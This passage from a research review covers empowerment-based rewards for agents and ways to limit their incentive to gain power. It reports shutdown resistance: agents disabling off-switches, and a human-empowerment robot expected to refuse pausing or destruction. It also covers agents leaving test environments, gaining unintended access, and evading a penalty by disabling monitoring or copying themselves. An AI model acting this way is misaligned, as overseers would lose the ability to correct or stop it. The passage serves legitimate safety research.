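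The agents also avoided and killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, they learned to build a kind of house from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. Ji and colleagues show selected episodes of building from all five runs but do not report how often the agents built houses or whether the houses helped them survive.

Some of this behaviour is close to what the reward directly measures. Only the inventory counts, so the classifier can identify a skill if it leaves the agent with a distinctive set of items. Collecting wood and using it to place a crafting table both change the inventory. The houses may therefore be partly a by-product of skills that use up materials in distinctive ways.

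The researchers also compared SEE with an agent rewarded only for staying alive. They say this agent learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting, though they give no figures. If so, the SEE agents' crafting is more than a side effect of trying to survive. But the comparison doesn't show whether the crafting comes from rewarding empowerment or from counting only the inventory. An agent rewarded for changing its inventory would have been a better control.

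### Gathering ability and spending it

Ji and colleagues observe that the position-seeking policy builds up empowerment and the skill policy uses it up. Their estimate of empowerment rises as the robot approaches the middle of the arena or the Crafter agent collects materials. The agent then gives up that position when it uses a skill to bring about one particular outcome, such as running to one side of the arena or turning wood into a table.

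The position-seeking policy holds the gripper behind the cubes, where it could push them in many directions, until the skill policy takes over. This matches the earlier calculations, in which an agent rewarded for POWER waits at a junction and never takes an exit. The two policies behave differently because they have separate rewards. The position-seeking policy gets no reward for using the options it has gained, while the skill policy is rewarded for producing recognisable outcomes, whether or not anybody wants them.

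The program also determines when gathering stops. It switches policies after 100 steps and resets the world after each episode, so the experiments can't show how much an agent would gather without resets, or whether it would ever stop.

### When a high score means little

An agent can get a high estimate of its ability by making changes that a classifier can recognise but that are too small to be useful. This happened in Ant with a version of SEE whose classifier learned only from skills that began at the recorded state. The classifier and the policies became sensitive to very small movements, so the estimate was high even though the robot hardly moved from its starting position.

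A more flexible classifier also worsened the results. In AntSoccer, the robot moved the ball through 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard method. In Ant, this classifier produced higher estimates of empowerment than the standard one, even though the robot ended up further from the middle.

The standard method limits the problem by adding random noise to the states used to train the classifier, so that it can't rely on changes smaller than the noise. The designer therefore has to decide how large a change must be to count as control. Noise that suits the position of a cube might hide a small but important change elsewhere, such as in the setting of a valve.

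The designer must also choose which variables count. Ant and AntSoccer differ mainly in this choice. The robot can score highly without touching the ball if all 42 features count, but must reach it if only the ball's position counts. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst, because full control over health includes being able to reduce it. An agent rewarded for such control could learn to injure itself.

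Salge and colleagues had made a similar choice by counting only the agent's location, which focused the agent on mobility. Both rewards determine what the agent seeks to control without specifying a task. The agent has no reason to protect anything else unless it affects what the agent is rewarded for controlling. A Crafter agent rewarded for control of its inventory could destroy a landscape without losing reward, as long as it could still get the materials it needed.

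Achievements are an imperfect check on the estimate. To turn the classifier's score into a lower bound on empowerment, SEE subtracts a correction that depends on how well other skills would explain the same outcome. The correction discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues leave it out for the first 30% of training and phase it in over the next 50%. In Crafter, the timing made a large difference:

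| When SEE applies the correction | Achievements per episode | Estimate of empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | More than 9 | No longer a lower bound |
| Phased in | 7 to 8 | Highest |
| Throughout training | Far fewer | Much lower |

The reward that produced the most achievements was therefore not a valid estimate of empowerment. In another version, the estimate collapsed while the agent's achievement count stayed high. A high count shows that an agent has learned to do useful things in the game, but not that it learned them by maximising empowerment.

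### Measuring language models

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner measured empowerment in agents that nobody had trained to maximise it. Their method converts records of what an agent read and did into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation can count as the same. A network then learns to score how well a situation matches what the agent saw later, once from the situation alone and once from the situation and the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

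In small text games where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as those values, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced the agent's empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rules of the games stayed the same, so the agent was using its options less well.

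The researchers tested four models on WebArena, a collection of mock websites. On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment tended to get more reward on their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, empowerment and reward were unrelated. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices, which a model can fail at even if it navigates well. Across all four sites together, the correlation was only 0.39.

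They also found two ways for an agent to get a high empowerment estimate while failing at its task. In 43 of 106 attempts on the mock Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment, most often for the real Reddit, and the variety of outside pages raised its estimate. In a customer-service test with retail tasks, all the models failed more than 90% of the time, and the smaller ones invented invalid commands. The method counted the variety of resulting error messages as control.

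A rise in empowerment when an agent leaves its test environment is a problem only if the purpose is to measure competence. It could be useful to somebody monitoring safety, but the estimate can't show why the agent left. In this case, the model seems to have failed to distinguish the copy of Reddit from the original.

A further test removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 tasks, while GPT-4o without memory and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed to log in. Typing valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure shows the error in the estimates. The difference between valid and invalid entries was statistically significant for passwords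 alone but not for usernames alone.

Song and colleagues propose using such estimates to detect agents that gain more access than their designers intended. In this test, the agent needed to log in to do its job, and the instructions printed in the paper's appendix give the address of a page of passwords. The test therefore shows that the measure can detect a moment when an agent gains access, but the measure can't distinguish permitted access from forbidden access. Song and colleagues also say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

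### No off-switch and no rival

The agents in these experiments face only lava, walls and the enemies built into Crafter. None of the experiments includes an off-switch, a person who might want to correct the agent, or another agent that learns to compete with it. Other researchers have studied agents that affect the empowerment of human users or bystanders.

Those enemies are the closest these experiments come to testing whether an agent resists shutdown. If shutdown ended the episode, an agent rewarded for its ability would lose the same future reward whether a zombie killed it or a person switched it off, so it would have the same kind of reason to prevent both. AUP would penalise the agent for preventing either.

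We still can't infer from how a SEE agent handles zombies that it would disable an off-switch. Zombies attack often, so the agent gets plenty of practice fighting them. If people rarely used an off-switch, the agent might never learn what the switch did.

The experiments also do not show whether rewarding ability makes an agent gather more power than rewarding a task would. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use Crafter's achievements only to evaluate their agents. They do not train another agent to maximise those achievements for comparison, though such an agent would also need wood and tools. None of the experiments includes an AUP agent.

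The Correction gridworld could be used to compare all three objectives directly. Turner and colleagues have already tested the task reward and the planning AUP agent in a version where the off-switch blocks the way to the goal, and the table below includes their results. A second version could put the goal cell next to the agent's starting position, with the switch within reach but out of the way. The table's other entries are predictions from the definitions, on the assumption that the agent has no ability once an episode ends.

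| Reward | Switch blocks the way to the goal | Switch is out of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Disables the switch | Goes straight to the goal |
| Task with AUP penalty | Leaves the switch alone | Goes straight to the goal |
| Level of ability at every step | Disables the switch | Disables the switch |

In both versions, the agent rewarded for ability would also stay away from the goal cell after disabling the switch, because reaching the goal ends the episode.

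## Ways to limit the incentive to gain power

Researchers have looked for rewards that weaken the incentive to gain power but keep the main benefits of rewarding ability, which are care for future options and a motive to practise. Some proposals compare the agent's ability with a default or restrict what its skills may do to the world. Others reward a person's ability instead of the agent's.

### Ability to complete future tasks

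Side effects matter, Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for being able to complete a second, unknown task that starts wherever the first one ends. Each possible future task $i$ has one goal state and gives 1 point for reaching it. In state $s$, the extra reward is

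$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the agent's attainable utility for it, which is $\gamma^n$ if the goal is $n$ steps away. $D(s)$ is 1 when the episode ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count. Krakovna and colleagues make every goal state equally likely and choose the highest $\beta$ that still lets the agent finish its current task.

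This is a repertoire reward, and it can set the agent against other people. If someone is eating, no future task can involve the food once it is gone, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. This is an example of the interference incentive described earlier. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted extra reward that policy $\pi$ collects from the start when there is no task reward, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The incentive exists when some policy $\pi$ satisfies

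$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In the earlier two-state example, the agent can stay in state 0 or follow the baseline to state 1, from which it can't return. Each step in state 0 earns $F(0) + \gamma F(1)$, up to a common factor, because the agent is already at one goal and one step from the other. Each step in state 1 earns only $F(1)$, up to the same factor. The agent does better by staying when $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this holds unless task 1 is at least 100 times as likely as task 0, so most distributions of future tasks create the incentive.

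The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed the baseline policy since the start and is now in state $s'$. Both agents then pursue the same future task, and the real one gets its point only when both have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, this replaces $V_i^*(s)$ with

$$\min\big(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\big)$$

For each task, the agent gets credit for the ability it has or the ability it would have had by default, whichever is lower. In the two-state example with equally likely tasks and $\gamma = 0.99$, staying earns 0.995 per step and leaving earns 0.50 without this comparison. With it, staying earns 0.495 and leaving still earns 0.50. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, with the comparison, no policy in a deterministic environment can collect more of the extra reward than the baseline policy.

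Taking the minimum separately for each task also prevents the agent from giving up one ability to gain another, which a cap on its total ability would allow.

The comparison removes all reward for extra ability, including the reward that makes empowerment useful for learning. In Crafter, an agent compared with one that stood still would earn nothing for gathering wood. The remaining incentive only guards against losses, and Krakovna and colleagues note that in deterministic worlds it is the same as the incentive created by relative reachability. It therefore shares the weakness of a decrease-only penalty, which doesn't deter an agent from disabling its off-switch.

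Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward on Q-learning agents in four gridworlds. Sushi is the conveyor-belt test from their 2018 paper, in which the agent interferes if it takes the dish. In the others, the agent's fastest route to the goal involves breaking a vase (Vase), pushing a box into a corner (Box) or pushing boxes against walls while collecting coins (Soko-coin). They compared their method with a reward for reversibility, the ability to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

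| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward fails in Box because every way of moving the box makes the starting state unreachable. The agent loses the whole reward whatever it does, so it takes the fastest route. The future-task reward still differs between the routes, because some future tasks involve moving the box.

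The exact method ran out of memory in the largest gridworld. A small neural network that estimates values for all goals could run there, but the agent using it still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward. In Sushi, the agent using the network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline, compared with 0.05 times with it.

The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere on those occasions, but it shouldn't break the vase itself on the others. To do both, it would have to know more than the average and predict what was going to happen this time. A designer can arrange this in a simulator by fixing the random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it elsewhere.

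They also assume that somebody supplies the baseline policy, which is hard when doing nothing is not a clear option. Because the comparison runs from the start of the episode, it can lead the agent to undo the rescue of a vase, as AUP's inaction baseline does. They suggest giving the task reward in every state where the vase is safe, so that the agent would lose reward by putting it back in danger.

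### Skills that leave the world alone

A designer who wants the agent to keep practising could reward skills and penalise changes to the world separately, for example by combining DIAYN's reward for recognisable skills with AUP's penalty. The two are compatible in principle, because AUP has no general penalty for becoming more skilled. But the agent receives the skill reward at every step, whereas AUP penalises each change only once.

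Suppose the parcel robot has eight skills but only seven distinct places to go. Two skills must share a place, and each earns 2 bits per step instead of 3 because the classifier can't tell them apart. If one of them smashes the vase, the classifier can recognise that skill, which then earns about 100 extra bits over the remaining 100 steps of the episode. With the three auxiliary goals from the first example and $\gamma = 0.996$, AUP's scaled penalty for breaking the vase is 0.34, so $\lambda$ has to be about 300 to prevent it. At that weight, AUP deducts about 0.8 bits for an ordinary step, more than a quarter of the most the robot can earn per step.

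This calculation follows from the two definitions, but no paper gives it. If the penalty compared the world with the inaction baseline, it would recur for as long as the vase stayed broken, so a designer could use a much smaller weight. But that baseline brings back the incentive to undo a rescue.

*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) modifies existing skill-discovery methods, including DIAYN, so that each skill controls a single variable, such as the position of one object, while minimising side effects on the rest. The paper reports that this makes exploration three times as efficient for the three methods tested. The skills also avoided side effects in later tasks even when the goal didn't include avoiding them, which plain DIAYN gives an agent no incentive to do.

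An agent with such skills could open one door without disturbing the rest of the room. The method doesn't measure whether controlling that door gives the agent power over anyone. As in Crafter, whoever chooses the variables decides what the agent learns to control. The method doesn't count side effects on anything they leave out.

Other researchers set limits on the skills. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a method for real robots, which can damage themselves by learning to fall over. A designer lists the safe states and writes a cost function $c$ that is positive only outside them. For every skill $z$, the robot must satisfy

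$$C(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, c(s_{t+i})\right] \leq 0$$

How strict the constraint is depends on the costs assigned to states. If safe states cost 0, no skill can include a planned visit to an unsafe state. If safe states cost −1 and unsafe states cost 1, a skill can keep the robot in unsafe states for up to half its discounted time. The constraint covers dangers the designer has thought of, such as falling, but the robot can still gather tools or block a doorway unless someone has marked those states as unsafe. AUP was meant for designers who can't write a complete list of unsafe states.

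Human judgement can replace some of that list. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) gives the example of a cooking robot that learns many uses for a kitchen knife, including harming people. Its method searches for diverse skills only in regions of the environment that people prefer. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) also combines diversity with human preferences. It found that a negative weight on its alignment term could produce skills contrary to human values, and recommends keeping the weight positive.

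*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) still describes how methods that ignore context tend to learn dangerous or unaligned skills, and it uses human feedback only on request. People giving feedback would probably reject a robot that waved a knife at someone, but they might well approve of one that tidied away all the keys. Feedback on visible behaviour therefore protects less well against a gradual gain in power than against obvious danger.

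### AUP without attainable utilities

By 2026, researchers had applied AUP's penalty beyond small games, but their version no longer had to measure the agent's ability. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati apply it to language-model agents while they work, using overseers' scores in place of Q-values. The system picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U(s,a)$ is the main agent's own score for action $a$ and $\Delta(s,a)$ is the overseers' total penalty for departing from a cautious default.

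The designer chooses a target rate of violations, $\alpha$, instead of a fixed penalty weight. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

With a target of 5% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation.

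Adding up the updates over $T$ actions shows why the method controls the violation rate:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta\, T}$$

If the weight stays within bounds, the last term shrinks to zero. Overman and Bayati prove that, under mild conditions, the agent always takes the default once the weight is high enough. If the default is harmless, violations then stop and the weight can't keep rising. This works only if, for every action the agent prefers to the default, at least one overseer gives the two different scores. Otherwise the action has no penalty, however large the weight.

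With this method, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games that also records ethical violations, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. Violation rates closely matched the targets in both tests.

This addresses the problems of computing Q-functions and choosing $\lambda$, but a target rate protects poorly against a single irreversible act. A target of 1% permits about ten violations in 1,000 actions, and one of them could be the agent copying itself to a computer nobody controls. The weight also depends on someone observing the losses, so the penalty would gradually weaken if the agent disabled the monitoring and the system recorded no further violations.

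Since $U$ can be any score, a designer could set it to empowerment and let the overseers restrain the agent. The overseers would penalise a gain in power only if it changed at least one of their scores. An overseer that checks whether code follows a project's conventions might not change its score when the code gives the agent a new password.

### A person's ability in place of the agent's

A designer can also reward the agent for a person's ability instead of its own. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) partly does this. Salge and Polani propose a kind of empowerment for each of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which robots must protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Human empowerment is a person's control over what that person will perceive, and transfer empowerment is a person's influence over what the robot will perceive.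 The proposal also keeps the robot's own empowerment, as a drive to preserve itself.

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but doesn't hurt the robot. The person has the most empowerment when the robot stands in the beam, though this matters only when the person is close enough to walk past it. The person has less when the robot stands right beside them and gets in the way. A robot maximising human empowerment would therefore block the laser and keep a little distance, without being told to do either.

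Another simulation has a safety system that shuts the robot down whenever a person comes too close. The robot's own empowerment falls near the person, which gives it a reason to stay away. Transfer empowerment is higher there, because one step by the person can stop the robot. Salge and Polani treat control over such a shared variable as a limited resource, so one agent can gain control only if the other loses it.

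Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay where a person can stop it, but not to accept being stopped permanently, because a person can't influence what a destroyed robot perceives. The robot resembles the agent that waits beside its off-switch, except that the person now has the option to stop it.

If the reward still includes the robot's own empowerment, some of the conflict with people remains. Salge and Polani describe a dungeon game by Guckelsberger and colleagues in which a companion character, rewarded for a mixture of these measures, first escaped its own death, then rescued the player, then dealt with the remaining threat to itself. In another test, where the player could kill the companion with an arrow, the companion avoided the line of fire. It was less inclined to flee when it assumed that the player was friendly.

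Human empowerment also requires the robot to recognise people and predict what they can perceive and do. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet but ignore slow damage. Salge and Polani compare this with environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to prevent harm later.

In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues reward an assistant for increasing a person's control, or empowerment, without inferring the person's goal. The assistant makes it easier for people to reach the goal themselves. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first successful use of empowerment to assist real human users. The method couldn't outperform an assistant that already knew the goal, but it could be useful when the goal is hard to infer.

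In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues made human empowerment easier to estimate in larger worlds, although they tested their method only with simulated people. They see the main risk as a conflict between a person's empowerment and that person's goal. Someone who puts all their savings into a house gives up other uses for the money, so an assistant rewarded for keeping their options open could have a reason to obstruct the purchase. The researchers also warn that changing one sign in the reward would make the assistant minimise a person's empowerment.

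### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that makes its user more able may also make someone else less able. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often this happens. Their gridworlds are 5 by 5 cells and contain a user, a bystander and an assistant, with walls and movable boxes as obstacles. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. The assistant learns to help the user, and its reward never includes the bystander.

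Yang and colleagues estimated how much the bystander's actions affected its situation three steps later and added this up over each episode. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and rewarded some assistants for the user's empowerment and others for progress towards the goal they inferred the user to have. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

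| What the assistant can do | Reward: user's empowerment | Reward: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two rewards gave statistically similar results in the first two rows and very different ones in the last two. The assistant helping with an inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander when it could. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment may have had less reason to freeze anyone, because the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

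Rewarding human ability did less harm than goal inference when the assistant was most capable, but it still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts. This happened even though the assistant wasn't rewarded for its own power. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

These figures are harder to interpret because the baseline is a random assistant. In another layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant sometimes moves the box. If the baseline were doing nothing, as in AUP, the bystander would have lost nothing. In the last row, a random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander sometimes, which would lower the baseline and could explain part of the fall to 27%.

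Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried this on 110 layouts. The original empowerment reward had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's task reward. With several bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each could do, and someone would have to decide how much each person counts.

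### Power shared among many people

A sum allows an assistant to take options from one person if it gives more to another. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed a measure that limits such trades. They start from a person's ability to attain goals, not from bits of information about actions. For person $h$ and goal $g$, let $C_h^g$ be the discounted probability that the person attains the goal, given how people actually behave and what the robot will do. With the settings they favour for individuals, the person's power is

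$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \left(C_h^g\right)^2$$

Squaring the probabilities makes the measure favour reliable control. A person who can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has 0 bits. Ordinary empowerment would give both 1 bit.

Because the measure of human power accounts for people's mistakes, the robot shouldn't offer people as many choices as possible. Heitzig and Potham model people as choosing better options more often, with a parameter $\beta_h$ that sets how reliably they do so. The best number of options is then about $e^{\beta_h} - 1$, or about 19 for $\beta_h = 3$. Beyond that number, errors reduce a person's power by more than the extra choices add. The robot also asks for confirmation before an irreversible act, because the person may have made a mistake. In their example, with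 a 10% error rate and a discount rate of 0.99, asking once is best.

To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose an assistant could raise its user from 3 bits to 5 by reducing a bystander from 1 bit to 0. The sum of their power would rise from 4 to 5, so an assistant rewarded for the sum would do it. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ falls from 0.68 to −0.04, so an assistant rewarded for $P$ would not. At this setting, if both people start with 1 bit, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that bit.

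The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested a similar measure in a gridworld where a locked door separates a person from the goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, even though it didn't know the goal. Unlike the agents rewarded for their own empowerment, it used the tool it gathered for somebody else. The test had only one person and no off-switch, so it couldn't show whether the robot would divide power fairly or accept correction.

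### Why a helpful robot may refuse to be switched off

Heitzig and Potham (2026) analysed the off-switch in theory, using a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Having the buttons adds to a person's power, because pausing or destroying the robot may be among the person's goals. But the person can do more in the rest of the world while the robot is running. The robot expects the person to press each button with some fixed probability. For most settings, it disables the destroy button and enables the pause button. It also disables the pause button if it expects the person to press the buttons too often, or if its help adds too much to the person's power.

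A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the destroy button gives a person 1 extra bit of power while the robot runs, the robot's help is worth $d$ bits, and the robot maximises the discounted sum of the person's power. If the person presses the button with probability $q$ at each step, the robot should leave it enabled only when

$$q < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\, d}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 1% per step if the robot's help is worth 1 bit, and 0.2% if it is worth 5 bits. A more useful robot is less willing to let people destroy it. A robot that overestimated its usefulness would behave the same way.

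Heitzig and Potham list "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused" among the likely effects of their objective. They also expect that a robot could gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand, and that it might mislead people about one another if this helped them coordinate. They are not sure these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it increases human power as the objective measures it. That defence depends on the robot's model of the world, and they warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model.

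Rewarding an agent for people's abilities instead of its own therefore removes the direct reward for power, but the agent still has a reason to seek power so that it can help them. AUP would penalise the robot for disabling the destroy button whether or not its help was valuable. Heitzig and Potham instead suggest making the robot assume there is a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even minimising human power. They propose this to make people less dependent on the robot and to protect them if it fails. It could also make the button more valuable to the robot, because people would need a way to stop it if it began acting in either of those ways.
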